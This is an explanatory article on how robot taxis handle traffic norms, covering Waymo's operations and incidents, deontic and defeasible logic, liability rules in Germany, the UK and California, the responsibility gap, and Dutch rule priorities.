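# Modelling the ethical and legal reasoning of a robot taxi driver

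## What a robot taxi does and which norms apply to it

A robot taxi, or robotaxi, carries paying passengers with no human driver on board. It is driven by an automated driving system, the hardware and software that perceives the road, plans and steers. Traffic law, taxi regulation and common morality all assume a human driver and give that driver many duties, such as keeping to the speed limit, letting ambulances through and not driving off while a customer is still getting in or out. A norm is any such standard of conduct, whether it comes from law, morality, custom or the company that runs the car. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists have been asking how a machine could respect norms written for human drivers.

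Robot taxis already operate in large numbers. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the leading American service. CNA's *Waymo to launch autonomous ride-hailing in Madrid next year* (2026) gives the company's October figures as more than 500,000 paid rides a week in more than 15 US cities. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, analysed more detailed data from California's Public Utilities Commission for the third quarter of 2026. Waymo completed 4.08 million driverless rides in the state that quarter, 1,528,823 of them in September. Apollo Go, owned by the internet company Baidu, is China's largest service, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis*. 杨 (2026), in *百度Q3财报*, reports from Baidu's quarterly results that Apollo Go had reached 30 cities by October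 and covered about 34 million autonomous kilometres in the quarter. The 30 cities probably include places such as London, where it is still only testing.

### One trip

A woman with a heavy suitcase stands outside her hotel in San Francisco and orders a robot taxi to a friend's house in San Mateo, some twenty miles south. The first decisions are whether to accept the ride and which roads to use. A human taxi driver would take the freeway, but a driverless Waymo is not allowed to. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company's driverless cars from state freeways on 11 November 2026, as Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*. Three of them had driven into a construction zone on 5 November, and the next day another had tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Waymo then suspended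 paid freeway rides everywhere it offered them, which *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) puts at five of its 13 US operating areas. Service on city streets continued.

Once the car is moving, the system repeats a cycle of perception, prediction and planning many times a second. Perception turns sensor readings into a picture of what is around the car and how fast those things are moving. Waymo's fifth-generation vehicle uses five lidars (which measure distance with laser pulses), six radars and 29 cameras (IBTimes UK, *Waymo Driverless Taxis Now on Freeways*, 2025). The system compares the picture with a detailed map. In a new city such as Toronto, Waymo first maps the streets, then tests with specialists behind the wheel (Waymo, 2026). Prediction estimates where each pedestrian, cyclist and car could be a few seconds from now. Planning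 compares paths the taxi might take and picks one, which the controls turn into steering and braking.

Norms matter mainly at the planning stage, where the system has to rank a path that crosses a solid line against one that waits behind the delivery van. But they also matter in perception, because a row of cones is both a set of obstacles and an official lane closure, and a patrol car weaving slowly across the freeway is both a slow vehicle and an order to stay behind it. If perception reports only the slow vehicle, the planner will reasonably choose to overtake, and something like this may have happened on 6 November. Construction zones have also been a persistent problem. Waymo had paused freeway service in May 2026, partly because of them, recalled 3,800 vehicles in June and returned to the freeways in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). CBS News'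 *Waymo robotaxis begin using freeways in San Francisco Bay Area* mentions clearer breaches on city streets, including a Waymo that passed a stopped school bus with its lights flashing in Atlanta and another that made an illegal U-turn in San Bruno.

Some developers do not separate the stages. Tesla uses what The Straits Times describes as an end-to-end neural network trained on video of human driving, a single learned system that turns camera images into driving commands. Such a system need not contain any code that states a traffic rule, which is important to the dispute over whether a car needs an explicit model of norms.

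When the software cannot decide what to do, it can call for remote assistance, in which a human advises or instructs the vehicle over a network. Hubbard counts 161,824 such stops in California in the third quarter, about four for every 100 rides, or roughly one every 200 miles. The software must therefore also decide when to ask for help and what to do while it waits. The norms of the road still apply to a car standing still in a traffic lane. Baron, in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*, recalls that San Francisco's emergency officials grew angry at robotaxis that repeatedly blocked their vehicles.

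The taxi now reaches the hotel, where the woman with the suitcase is waving. A bicycle lane runs along the kerb, and a sign forbids stopping anywhere on the block. If the sign forbade only parking, many traffic codes would let the taxi stop for as long as she needed to board. The taxi can stop anyway, circle the block, cancel the ride, or drive on to the next legal space and make her walk. Each choice lets down the city, the cyclists, the passenger or the company.

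Dropping her off in San Mateo raises the same difficulty, with the added danger of an opening door. In June 2025 a woman who had been severely injured in a bicycle crash in San Francisco sued Waymo. As Baron summarises her claim, the taxi had stopped beside a cycle lane where stopping was forbidden, and somebody getting out swung a door open in front of her, which the car's "Safe Exit" system failed to prevent. The taxi's part in this was choosing where to stop. In a few places planners have removed the problem by setting aside areas for stopping. At Las Vegas airport, for instance, Waymo picks up and drops off passengers in zones reserved for autonomous vehicles.

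After a passenger leaves, the car still has to decide whether to park, head for the next likely customer or cruise. By Hubbard's figures, 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California in the third quarter had no rider. How much empty driving a company may fairly add to a crowded street is also a question about norms, though hardly one that a traffic code covers.

### Four sources of norms on one street

The law prohibits stopping on the street outside the hotel and limits speed there to 35 miles per hour. A driver who ignores the no-stopping sign risks a fine. Morality can require more than the law does. If the passenger walks with a stick, a decent driver stops on her side of the road, even if the far side would be just as legal and a minute quicker. Custom is what local drivers expect of one another. They tolerate a taxi that stops in the lane for twenty seconds with its hazard lights on, and they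 tend to drive a little over the limit when everyone else does. Company policy consists of the operator's rules for its own fleet, such as a top speed below the legal limit.

That last example is real. Google, which began the project that became Waymo, once capped its test cars at 25 miles per hour for safety, even on roads with a limit of 35. Police in California stopped one driving at 24 with a long queue behind it, because state law also forbids driving slowly enough to impede the normal movement of traffic. The company's cautious policy conflicted with both custom and law. The later policy on Los Angeles freeways was to keep to the posted limit, "though that could change as the technology evolves", according to FOX 11's *Driverless Waymo taxis begin operating on Los Angeles freeways*. One of the first riders there graded the trip a B-plus and wished the car would go faster.

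Most of the time the four sources agree, and a robot taxi can brake for a pedestrian without identifying which one it is following. The differences between them matter when they conflict. An operator can change its own policy overnight, but it cannot change the traffic code, and nobody can change a custom simply by deciding to. The penalties also differ. Other drivers honk at a taxi that breaks custom, while a company whose taxis break the law often enough can lose its access to the freeway.

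### Obligation, prohibition, permission and defeasible rules

Whatever its source, a norm can require an action (an obligation), forbid it (a prohibition) or allow it (a permission). Deontic logic, the logic for reasoning about these notions, needs only one of them to define the other two. If O(p) means "it is obligatory that p", then p is forbidden when not-p is obligatory, F(p) = O(not-p), and permitted when not-p is not obligatory, P(p) = not-O(not-p).

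Even this small vocabulary prevents some mistakes. O(p) does not imply p, because a car may be obliged to stop but drive on. The obligation still holds, and the car has breached it. A speed limit of 35 is a prohibition, F(faster than 35), and it does not imply permission to drive at any lower speed. Google's slow car complied with the limit but violated a separate prohibition.

The simple logic fails in the stopping case. Let s stand for "the taxi stops at this kerb". The sign yields O(not-s). Suppose that the taxi's duty to its waiting passenger yields O(s). Standard deontic logic has an axiom that excludes such a pair, so a rulebook that produces both is contradictory. In classical logic, any conclusion follows from a contradiction, including that any given action is obligatory. Human drivers face such conflicts every day without drawing arbitrary conclusions from them.

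The usual repair is the defeasible rule, a rule that holds unless an exception or a stronger rule sets it aside. With an arrow for "normally leads to", the street outside the hotel has at least these:

- r1: no-stopping zone ⇒ O(not-s)
- r2: passenger waiting here ⇒ O(s)
- r3: police officer orders the car to stop here ⇒ O(s)

Dutch traffic law, for example, explicitly ranks an authorised official's instructions above signs and general rules, so r3 takes priority over r1. When an officer raises a hand, the conclusion O(s) stands and O(not-s) is dropped, so no contradiction arises. Rule r1 still applies in other cases. There is no such ranking between r1 and r2. Rule r2 is also too crude, because the taxi owes the woman a pickup, and a stop around the corner might do unless she cannot walk that far with her suitcase. Resolving the conflict between r1 and r2 requires an account of what a taxi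 owes its passenger, its company and the city.

### Why two fields of research took up the case

Machine ethics combines computer science and moral philosophy to study how to build machines that act acceptably on their own. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer et al., 2020) lists driving among the occupations once thought purely human that machines are taking over. It also describes the philosopher James Moor's scale of ethical agents. An ethical-impact agent merely affects people, as a factory robot does when it replaces a worker. An implicit ethical agent, such as an aircraft autopilot, has safety built into its design but no ethics in its program. An explicit ethical agent uses moral premises in its own decisions. A full ethical agent can also justify its judgments, which so far only humans do. A robot taxi is at least an implicit agent, but whether it should be an explicit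 one is disputed.

Some writers hold that a machine should not act autonomously where people disagree about the right thing to do. Tolmeijer and colleagues reply that deciding not to act also has a moral side, and that holding machines back forgoes their benefits. Their example is that autonomous cars could prevent crashes. This argument is especially strong for a taxi already moving at thirty miles an hour, because it cannot avoid acting, and even a sudden stop can hurt people.

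Waymo's safety data cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. They show 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, against a benchmark of 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. The benchmark leaves out freeways, where the November trouble occurred, and Waymo compiles the comparison itself, though from crash reports that federal rules require it to file. Even at the lower rate, its cars were in roughly 180 crashes with a reported injury, regardless of who was at fault. A robot taxi's mistakes can therefore injure people, whereas a mistake in most legal software would lose someone money or time.

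The other field, AI and law, builds computer models of legal reasoning, and a self-driving car differs from nearly everything the field had modelled before. Older legal software helps a person do legal work, such as a caseworker deciding on a benefit claim or a lawyer preparing arguments. The car's system acts without such a person and has to classify its own conduct, often with nobody able to check or overrule it in time. A court has to establish what somebody did in the past, whereas the car has to judge single manoeuvres it might make in the next few seconds. It has no witnesses or documents to assess, but it still has to work out the facts from uncertain perception. Some older programs also looked ahead, for drafting contracts or designing tax schemes, but they dealt with whole classes of actions further in the future.

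In other respects the car's task looks easier. It has no opponent in court, so it has less use for the methods of argument and counterargument that have taken up much of the field's effort. Its cases are overwhelmingly mundane, because it only has to drive lawfully, not decide who is to blame for an accident. A learned system whose workings nobody can read is also less objectionable in a car than in a courtroom, because a judge must give reasons, while a passenger mostly wants a lawful ride. If something goes wrong, a log of what the system did internally might be enough of an explanation.

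Those last two points have held up less well than the others. At 500,000 rides a week, a situation that arises once in 100,000 rides happens about five times a week, too often for an operator to treat it as a curiosity. As for explanation, Kelety reports that the California DMV will lift its freeway ban only when Waymo shows it has corrected the deficiencies behind the incidents. Waymo can use a log to establish what three cars did in a construction zone, but the log is much weaker evidence that the next car will behave differently.

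A robot taxi also differs from a program that assesses benefit claims because its purpose is to take people places, not to apply the law. What it should do depends on legal rules, but also on convention, common sense and the purpose of the trip, and these sometimes outweigh the legal rules. For example, few people would blame a driver for slowly passing a broken-down van where changing lanes is forbidden, if nothing is coming the other way. The car's designers still need a precise statement of what the law requires, if only to ensure that any departure from it is deliberate.

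## Who counts as the driver when nobody is driving

Early on 27 September 2025, police in San Bruno, a suburb south of San Francisco, were looking for drunk drivers when a Waymo made an illegal U-turn in front of them. They pulled it over and found no driver and, according to KGO's *Waymo pulled over by San Bruno police for making illegal U-turn* (2025), no passenger either. Popular Science's *What happens when driverless cars break the law?* recounts that the officers reached a Waymo representative through the car's speakers and reported a "glitch". They wrote no ticket because, as the department explained online, their "citation books don't have a box for 'robot'".

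A San Bruno sergeant quoted by Newsday (2025) said that police could ticket only a human driver or operator for a moving violation. Jonathan Groveman, a spokesperson for the California DMV, explains in the Los Angeles Times' *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed* that such a ticket goes on somebody's driving licence, so police had to issue it to a licensed person.

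Nobody doubted that the car in San Bruno was Waymo's. Since 2012, California's Vehicle Code has defined the operator of an autonomous vehicle as the person in the driver's seat or, if the seat is empty, whoever "causes the autonomous technology to engage". A company can be a person under that code, so Waymo was arguably the car's operator, although it had no driver's licence.

### Three roles in one word

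The driver of an ordinary taxi controls the vehicle, is bound by the traffic rules, and answers for a breach by paying the fine or losing the licence. The law has long allowed some separation of these three roles, as when an employer pays for damage that an employed driver causes. A robot taxi separates them completely. The automated driving system controls the car, but it cannot pay a fine or appear in court, and it is doubtful whether a rule can bind it at all. Lawmakers therefore have to decide whom the traffic rules bind and who answers for a breach, and different lawmakers have made different choices.

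The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a 1968 treaty that most European countries have joined and the United States has not, was written for vehicles with human drivers. Article 8 requires every moving vehicle to have a driver who can control it at all times, and Article 1 defines a driver as a person who drives. Together these ruled out an empty car. An amendment in force since 2016 still required a driver but allowed systems that influence the driving, provided that they met UN technical rules or the driver could override them or switch them off.

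Article 34 bis, in force since July 2022, went further by treating a car as having a driver while it uses an automated driving system that complies with national technical rules, any applicable international ones, and national law on how such cars may operate. This applies only within the country whose rules the system meets. It is a legal fiction that does not make the system a driver, and each country still decides whom the traffic rules bind and who is responsible for a breach. A UN expert group has been working since 2021 on a separate instrument for automated vehicles in traffic. Another UN body writes the international technical rules, which cover the approval of equipment and leave liability to national law.

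Germany used that freedom early. Its 2021 amendment to the Road Traffic Act lets cars without a driver operate in approved areas under a "technical supervisor", a human being who can deactivate the car from a distance and approve manoeuvres that it proposes. If the car can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it has to stop in a safe state, offer a way out and wait for approval. The supervisor does not steer and need not watch the car constantly. The Act then divides up the duties that used to fall on the driver:

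- The manufacturer has to build a car that can obey the traffic rules by itself.
- The keeper, meaning the person or company that runs the car, has to maintain it and make sure that somebody does the supervisor's job.
- The supervisor has to react to the car's signals and contact the passengers when it has stopped itself.

The keeper is liable for injuries whether or not anyone was at fault, as keepers of ordinary cars in Germany already were. The cap for deaths and injuries in one accident is 10 million euros, twice the usual amount. If the car can still hand control back to a human, however, German law says that whoever switches the automation on remains the driver, even with their hands off the wheel.

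The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives most of the driver's role to companies. The government may authorise a car as self-driving only if an "authorised self-driving entity" takes responsibility for how it drives, under safety principles that refer to careful and competent human drivers. A person at the controls of such a car is a "user-in-charge" and commits no offence through the way the car drives itself. A robot taxi has no user-in-charge, so a licensed operator must oversee the trip. The authorities can fine either company and withdraw its authorisation or licence. Under a 2018 act, an injured person claims from the car's insurer, which can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

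Some countries still require a human driver. Poland, for example, has allowed tests of autonomous cars on public roads since 24 June 2026, but only with a licensed driver on board (GeekWeek, *Zmiana przepisów. Co się dzieje, gdy samochody autonomiczne łamią prawo?*).

### California's operator, manufacturer and missing driver

California rewrote its rules through Assembly Bill 1777, a 2024 statute, and through regulations that the DMV adopted in April 2026. The definitions are in the California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, and they apply to commercial service as well as testing. A driver is the natural person who drives or physically controls the car when it is not in autonomous mode, so a car in autonomous mode has no driver under this definition.

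A passenger who summons the car through an app and enters a destination does not become its operator, because the passenger does not engage the self-driving technology. Remote assistance does not count as driving either. An employee giving assistance may suggest a way round a parked van, but a remote driver brakes or steers the car in real time.

The manufacturer is the company that matters most. Under the statutory definition in AGORA's *California AB 1777 (Autonomous vehicles)* (2024), the manufacturer is whoever originally built the vehicle with the autonomous technology in it or, if the technology was added later, whoever installed it. Waymo therefore counts as the manufacturer of cars that Jaguar built. The definition may become harder to apply. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, points out in Popular Science that one company might develop the system,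 a second put it on a vehicle and a third buy the vehicles.

Under the California DMV's deployment rules, the manufacturer certifies that its system is designed to comply with the Vehicle Code and local ordinances, except where safety requires otherwise. This differs from a human driver's duty to stop at a red light, because a manufacturer can fulfil its duty to design a car that stops at red lights even if one of its cars runs one.

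| | Controls the car | Has duties under the driving rules | Answers for a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary taxi | Human driver | Human driver | Human driver; the employer often pays for damage |
| Germany | System, with some manoeuvres subject to a supervisor's approval | Manufacturer, keeper and technical supervisor | Keeper, regardless of fault |
| UK | System | Authorised entity and licensed operator | Both companies to the authorities; the insurer to the injured |
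| California | System | Manufacturer | Manufacturer to the DMV; ordinary injury law decides who pays |

The last entry is deliberate. The DMV drafted a rule that would have made manufacturers liable when a test car's technology was at fault for a collision, but dropped it in 2017, saying that existing law already had well-established principles for apportioning fault (Squire Patton Boggs, *Driverless Vehicles Soon to Be a Reality on California's Roads*, 2018). The state does require each manufacturer to show that it can cover five million dollars in claims.

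### The notice of noncompliance

If the San Bruno car had made its U-turn a year later, the officers could have issued a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". Since 1 July 2026, police officers may issue this notice when they observe an alleged traffic violation by a car in autonomous mode. The officer confirms that the technology was engaged and records the alleged violation, the date, time and place, and the licence plate.

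The notice of noncompliance is addressed to the manufacturer, not to anyone in the car. After a traffic stop, the officer gives their name and department, as they would to any motorist, and leaves the notice in the car with the registration and insurance documents. If the company has sent someone to the scene, the officer can give that person the notice instead. California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) adds that the officer may tell the remote operator that a notice is coming. If the officer saw the violation but did not stop the car, copies go to the manufacturer and the DMV within 72 hours of the incident.

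The manufacturer then has 72 hours to file the notice electronically with the DMV. An officer who reasonably believed that the car's behaviour endangered somebody can mark the form for priority review, which cuts the time to 24 hours. Public.Law's *Vehicle Code section 38752* counts the 72 hours from issuance, unless the DMV sets another period, but the DMV's regulations count from receipt. If an officer leaves a paper notice in an empty car, receipt could come hours after issuance, since the company may not find the notice until the car returns to its depot. Counting from issuance would be better for priority notices.

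Once the DMV has the notice, it can demand sensor data, video, and the braking and steering commands the system issued. It then decides what the company must fix. The notice does not create a presumption that the car is unsafe, and the manufacturer may contest it.

The notice also carries no fine and no licence points. Land Line, a truckers' magazine, reported critics' complaint that AB 1777 itself attached no consequence to a notice, or even to hiding one. The regulations partly address this complaint. Regulators can restrict, suspend or revoke a company's permit if it fails to file in time, and Groveman says they can do the same for repeated violations or a fault that the company cannot correct. In Popular Science, Matthew Raifman of UC Berkeley compares this to the way regulators treat a power plant, whose permit is at risk if it pollutes too much, whereas a resident who pollutes a back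 yard gets a citation.

The comparison is a good one because a robot taxi's mistake is rarely limited to one car. Every car running the same software would probably have made that U-turn. Fining one car would not change how the others drive, while a condition on the permit applies to the whole fleet. But for an ordinary illegal turn, the DMV has few penalties that are stronger than a request to fix the software and milder than a restriction on the fleet.

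The DMV normally gives 30 days' notice before restricting a permit, but it can act at once if it finds an "imminent hazard", which its rules define as a substantial likelihood of severe injury before an investigation could finish. It can do this even if the police have issued no notices. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the DMV made this finding when it imposed the November freeway ban. A company in that position has five days to request a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days of the request, and the ban stays in force meanwhile.

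The DMV does not appear to have published a count of the notices, so it is unclear how often police use them. Their main effect may be outside traffic enforcement. The lawyer Garcia (2026), in *Calif. AV Notices Reshape Crash Data Preservation, Discovery*, expects them to affect how companies respond to crashes and what evidence they must hand over in civil suits. For example, an injured cyclist's lawyer would want to know how many notices the company had already received for the same manoeuvre.

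Under Senate Bill 1246, robotaxi companies will face local fines from 1 July 2028 if their cars block emergency services for more than 30 minutes, according to Engadget's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*. The same law requires remote drivers to be in the United States and to hold American licences. Dave Cortese, the state senator who introduced the bill, explained the reasoning to CBS News for *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets*, saying that when a car has no driver, the nearest human is the remote operator. The law will therefore again include a licensed person, whom the San Bruno police could not find, but as a remote operator.

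### Reading "system" for "driver"

A simpler approach would keep the traffic code as it is and read "driver" as "system" throughout. Gregory Keating, a law professor at the University of Southern California, comes close to this when he tells Popular Science that the law should treat driverless cars like any other licensed driver. The substitution works for much of the code. A rule that the driver must stop at a red light concerns where the car is and when, so it applies equally well when software does the stopping.

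In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets federal standards for vehicles, while the states license drivers and write the traffic rules. NHTSA's standards defined the driver as the occupant sitting immediately behind the steering control. In a 2016 letter to Google, the agency's chief counsel accepted that in a car no occupant could drive, the "driver" was whatever did the driving. This settled only some of Google's questions, because one standard required a brake operated by a foot control, which assumes a human driver. NHTSA still handles such cars partly by exemption. It granted one to Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox for its purpose-built vehicles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026). California's AB 1777 gives way to NHTSA's rules where the two conflict.

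Sobriety is a harder case than the brake pedal. Replacing "driver" with "system" produces the rule "No system may drive under the influence of alcohol", which every robot taxi already obeys and which protects nobody. The original rule is meant to keep people from driving when they cannot do it safely, and a mud-covered lidar or an outdated map can impair a machine much as alcohol impairs a person. California's rules cover this in other terms. The manufacturer has to describe the conditions in which the system cannot drive reliably, and the car has to be able to bring itself to a safe stop if the system fails. Substitution therefore preserves the rule's purpose only if "drunk" is first replaced with "unfit to drive", and nothing in the word "driver" indicates that this change is needed.

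In a 2024 paper on legal explanations for the designers of autonomous cars, Yu and Lu ask whether a passenger alone in the car must stay sober as a driver would. The sensible answer depends on whether the passenger may have to drive. Someone who may have to take the wheel within seconds must be fit to do so. A robot taxi passenger won't have to, and California's definition gives the passenger no role in operating the car. The police in San Bruno would have wanted a drunk person to ride in a robot taxi rather than drive.

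After a crash, drivers in California have to exchange details, including a name, an address and a driving licence number. Robot taxis crash often enough for this to matter. Waymo had reported 186 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2026 by early October, most of them without apparent injury, and its car was standing still in 82 of them. The software has neither a home address nor a licence, so the regulations instead require the car to be able to display or transmit the details of its owner or operator. Unlike a human driver, the car must also store its sensor data from at least the last 30 seconds before a collision, and the company must keep the data for three years.

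A robot taxi can fulfil only part of a driver's duty to give aid. In California, a driver involved in a crash that injures somebody must give reasonable assistance, which includes arranging transport to a doctor if the person needs one. The car can stop and its remote staff can call an ambulance, but neither can press a cloth to a wound or move someone out of the traffic. In Germany a passenger might have to help, because the criminal code there obliges anyone present at an accident to give the help that can reasonably be expected. California imposes no such general duty on bystanders, so an obligation that every human taxi driver carries has partly disappeared there, although no legislator decided that it should. The "local incident technicians" whom Senate Bill 1246 will require may restore some of it, but their job is to deal with the car and they are unlikely to arrive in the first minute.

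### The driver and the dog

Sometimes the substitution leaves a clear rule without its justification. Yu and Lu (2024), in *Explaining Non-monotonic Normative Reasoning using Argumentation Theory with Deontic Logic*, imagine a crash involving a car that carries a driver and a pet dog. They say the law clearly requires protecting the driver first, because the driver is a human being and the law classes a pet as property. They warn that the example may not match actual legal provisions in detail, and it is best treated as a simplified model.

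When an automated driving system replaces the driver, a literal reading of the rule would require the car to protect its own computer before the dog. Few people would accept that because, as Yu and Lu point out, a driving system is neither a citizen nor alive, so the old explanation no longer applies. The law needs a new reason whether it favours the system or the dog.

The trouble shows up if one writes the rule out with its reason included. "Protect the driver before the dog" is a shortened form of something like this:

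- human(x) and property(y) ⇒ O(protect x before y)

The short version of the rule follows from the long one only if we assume that the driver is human, which is false when a system drives. The long version then yields no conclusion, because the computer and the dog are both property, but the short version still yields one. A programmer who encoded the short version would create a bug that no test with human drivers could reveal. Yu and Lu's system, LeSAC, guards against this by linking each norm to the principle behind it.

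Something else then has to fill the gap, and the obvious candidate is that a dog can suffer and a computer, as far as anyone knows, cannot. German civil law already partly makes such a distinction by stating that animals are not things, though it mostly applies the rules for things to them.

If a passenger rides with the dog, the long rule works again and the passenger comes first, though the passenger has no duty to stay sober. The word "driver" had combined a claim to protection, which people have because they are human, with duties they have because they control a car. Anyone in the vehicle has that claim, but the duties have to go to whoever can carry them out.

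### The responsibility gap

If those duties go to a company and a machine, there may be crashes for which nobody is truly to blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias named this worry the responsibility gap in 2004. The argument runs as follows for a robot taxi that kills a pedestrian.

1. People deserve blame for a harm only if they controlled what caused it and could have foreseen it.
2. The system selected the fatal manoeuvre, and no human controlled it at that moment.
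3. The system learned much of its behaviour from data, so no engineer or manager could have foreseen the manoeuvre.
4. The system cannot deserve blame, because it has no mind that could be guilty.
5. So nobody deserves blame for the death, although a human driver who did the same might have.
6. If nobody deserves blame for a harm, nobody answers for it.

Most lawyers would first dispute the last step, because law regularly makes people answer for harm without a culpable mind. German keepers and British insurers have to pay whether or not they did anything wrong, and a Californian notice of noncompliance does not depend on what anyone intended. These systems name the responsible party in advance, based on its position, so the victim does not have to search through a company for the engineer whose decision caused the crash. Santoni de Sio (2016), in *Ethics and Self-driving Cars*, a white paper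 for the Dutch road authority, asked for such schemes before automated cars arrived, in both criminal and compensation law.

The third premise is also weaker than it looks. Blame seldom requires that anyone could have foreseen the particular manoeuvre on the particular street, which may well have been impossible. Before Waymo's cars returned to the freeways in July 2026, NHTSA had reported at least 13 cases in which they drove into active construction zones, according to Popular Science. The company could therefore foresee that another such error might happen, even though it could not know where.

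Santoni de Sio's position bears on the second premise. He argued that automated driving should stay under "meaningful human control", which can be indirect, through good design or supervision. He doubted that full automation could yet meet that standard, and he expected a human driver or supervisor to remain involved for another ten to fifteen years. Waymo's service partly fits his prediction. A human is still available, but under California's definitions that person is an adviser who helps when the car is stuck, and a car that enters a closed lane without detecting a problem will not request help.

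The legal reply does not refute the claim about blame. Compensating a family does not establish that somebody did wrong, and a serious charge such as manslaughter still needs a person at fault. The UK has tried to find one by looking further back in time, at conduct that people did control. Its 2024 Act makes it a crime for the companies to withhold safety information about their cars or to give false information. The penalty is heavier if somebody dies or is seriously injured as a result, and senior managers can be guilty along with the company.

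Nobody is to blame for a death caused by a carefully tested system whose makers were honest and had no reason to expect the error. The same is true when a healthy driver has a first, unforeseeable heart attack at the wheel and hits someone on the pavement, and few people think such cases make human driving unacceptable. This gap in responsibility therefore existed before robot taxis, and how much it matters depends largely on how many such deaths there are.

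## Exceptions and priorities among traffic rules

A robot taxi's software has to apply a traffic code whose rules conflict. Suppose the taxi approaches a junction in the Netherlands as another car comes from the right. The general rule requires the taxi to give way, but a sign gives the taxi's road priority, so it may go first. The traffic light is red, so it must stop, but a police officer in the middle of the junction waves it through. Each of these instructions reverses the one before. A human driver would barely notice a conflict, because drivers learn early on that signs override general rules, lights override signs, and an officer overrides all of them.

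Lawyers have two old principles for conflicts outside that ranking. A specific rule overrides a general one (*lex specialis*), and a rule from a higher source overrides one from a lower source (*lex superior*), as a statute overrides a regulation made under it. Both principles are easy to write down, but it is harder to find out which rules in a real traffic code conflict and whether the principles always resolve those conflicts.

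### How Dutch law ranks its rules

Prakken, in *On the Problem of Making Autonomous Vehicles Conform to Traffic Law*, did that work for the Netherlands. Two texts matter there. The Road Traffic Act 1994 is a statute. The Traffic Rules and Signs Regulations 1990 rank below it but contain nearly all the concrete rules, along with several articles for settling conflicts:

| Conflict | What prevails | Article of the Regulations |
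|---|---|---|
| Sign against general rule | The sign | 63 |
| Temporary sign against permanent sign | The temporary sign | 63a |
| One speed limit against another | The lower limit | 63b |
| Traffic light against sign, on who gives way | The light | 64 |
| Official's instruction against sign or rule | The instruction | 84 |

Article 63b, on speed limits, differs slightly from the other articles because two speed limits do not strictly contradict each other. A car driving at 30 obeys both a limit of 30 and a limit of 50, so the lower limit applies.

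The Regulations separate general rules from exceptions by design, which makes lex specialis easy to apply. Article 15 first requires drivers at a junction to give way to traffic from the right. Its second paragraph requires drivers on unpaved roads to give way to those on paved ones, and all drivers to give way to trams. A tram coming from the left therefore goes first.

Lex superior matters mainly because of Article 5 of the Act, which forbids anyone to endanger or obstruct traffic. It covers dangerous manoeuvres that no specific rule forbids, and it is also an implicit exception to every rule in the Regulations. For example, a green light permits the taxi to enter a junction, but not if a cyclist has just fallen in front of it. Lex superior and lex specialis conflict in this case, because Article 5 comes from a higher source but the rule on green lights is more specific. Prakken gives priority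 to the higher source, whereas a program that applied lex specialis first would drive on.

Legislation does not settle every conflict between traffic rules. Under Article 54, drivers must give way to all other traffic during special manoeuvres, such as setting off, reversing or changing lanes. This can contradict the ordinary rules of priority, and no written principle ranked the two until the Dutch Supreme Court decided in 2002 that Article 54 prevails. A taxi sets off from the kerb after every pickup, so a programmer who had read only the legislation would not know which rule takes priority in one of the taxi's most common manoeuvres.

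At least one awkward case seems to remain. The duty to obey officials is also in the Act, as Article 12, so it has the same rank as Article 5. Suppose an officer waves the taxi forward and has not seen a child stepping off the pavement. Article 84 ranks the officer's order only above signs and rules, and lex specialis arguably favours obeying it. Any decent driver would wait, and so should the software, but somebody would have to add that priority by hand. Prakken suggests using a formal version of the code to test the legislation itself, by checking whether every conflict in it has a resolution. Such a check ought to find cases like this one before they occur on the road.

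### Keep right, written two ways

Prakken's worked example concerns the choice of lane. Drivers must keep to the right as far as possible, but not in a traffic jam on a motorway, and an official's instruction overrides both rules. The most direct way to write this keeps one line for each article and states the priorities separately:

- Article 3: on a public road ⇒ O(keep to the rightmost lane)
- Article 13: in a traffic jam on a motorway ⇒ not-O(keep to the rightmost lane)
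- Article 82: an official orders x ⇒ O(x)
- Priorities: 82 > 3 and 82 > 13 (both from Article 84), and 13 > 3 (lex specialis)

On a quiet motorway, only Article 3 applies, and the car must keep right. In a jam, Articles 3 and 13 both apply and contradict each other. Article 13 takes priority, so the car may use any lane. If an officer then orders traffic out of the right lane, Article 82 takes priority over Article 3, and the car must leave that lane.

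The second form has no priorities between these rules. Each rule carries its own exceptions instead:

- Article 3: on a public road, and no exception to Article 3 ⇒ O(keep to the rightmost lane)
- E1: in a traffic jam on a motorway ⇒ exception to Article 3
- E2: an official orders the car out of the rightmost lane ⇒ exception to Article 3
- Article 13: in a traffic jam on a motorway, and no exception to Article 13 ⇒ not-O(keep to the rightmost lane)
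- E3: an official orders the car out of the rightmost lane ⇒ exception to Article 13

Article 82 is unchanged. A further step, predicate completion, turns each list of exceptions into a definition, so an exception to Article 3 exists if and only if one of the listed conditions holds. Without this step, the software could fail to find an exception but could never infer that there was none.

The two forms should give the same answers, but it is easy to make a mistake in the second. Suppose the officer orders the car *into* the right lane during a jam. E1 switches off Article 3. Nothing switches off Article 13, so the car is not obliged to keep right, while Article 82 obliges it to do exactly that. The result is a contradiction, which takes a further exception to remove:

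- E4: an official orders the car into the rightmost lane ⇒ exception to Article 13

E3, by contrast, hardly matters to the logic, because being free to leave a lane is compatible with being ordered to leave it. Prakken offers his clauses only as a sketch and leaves the list of exceptions open. In the first form the problem does not arise, because Article 82 outranks Article 13 whatever the officer orders.

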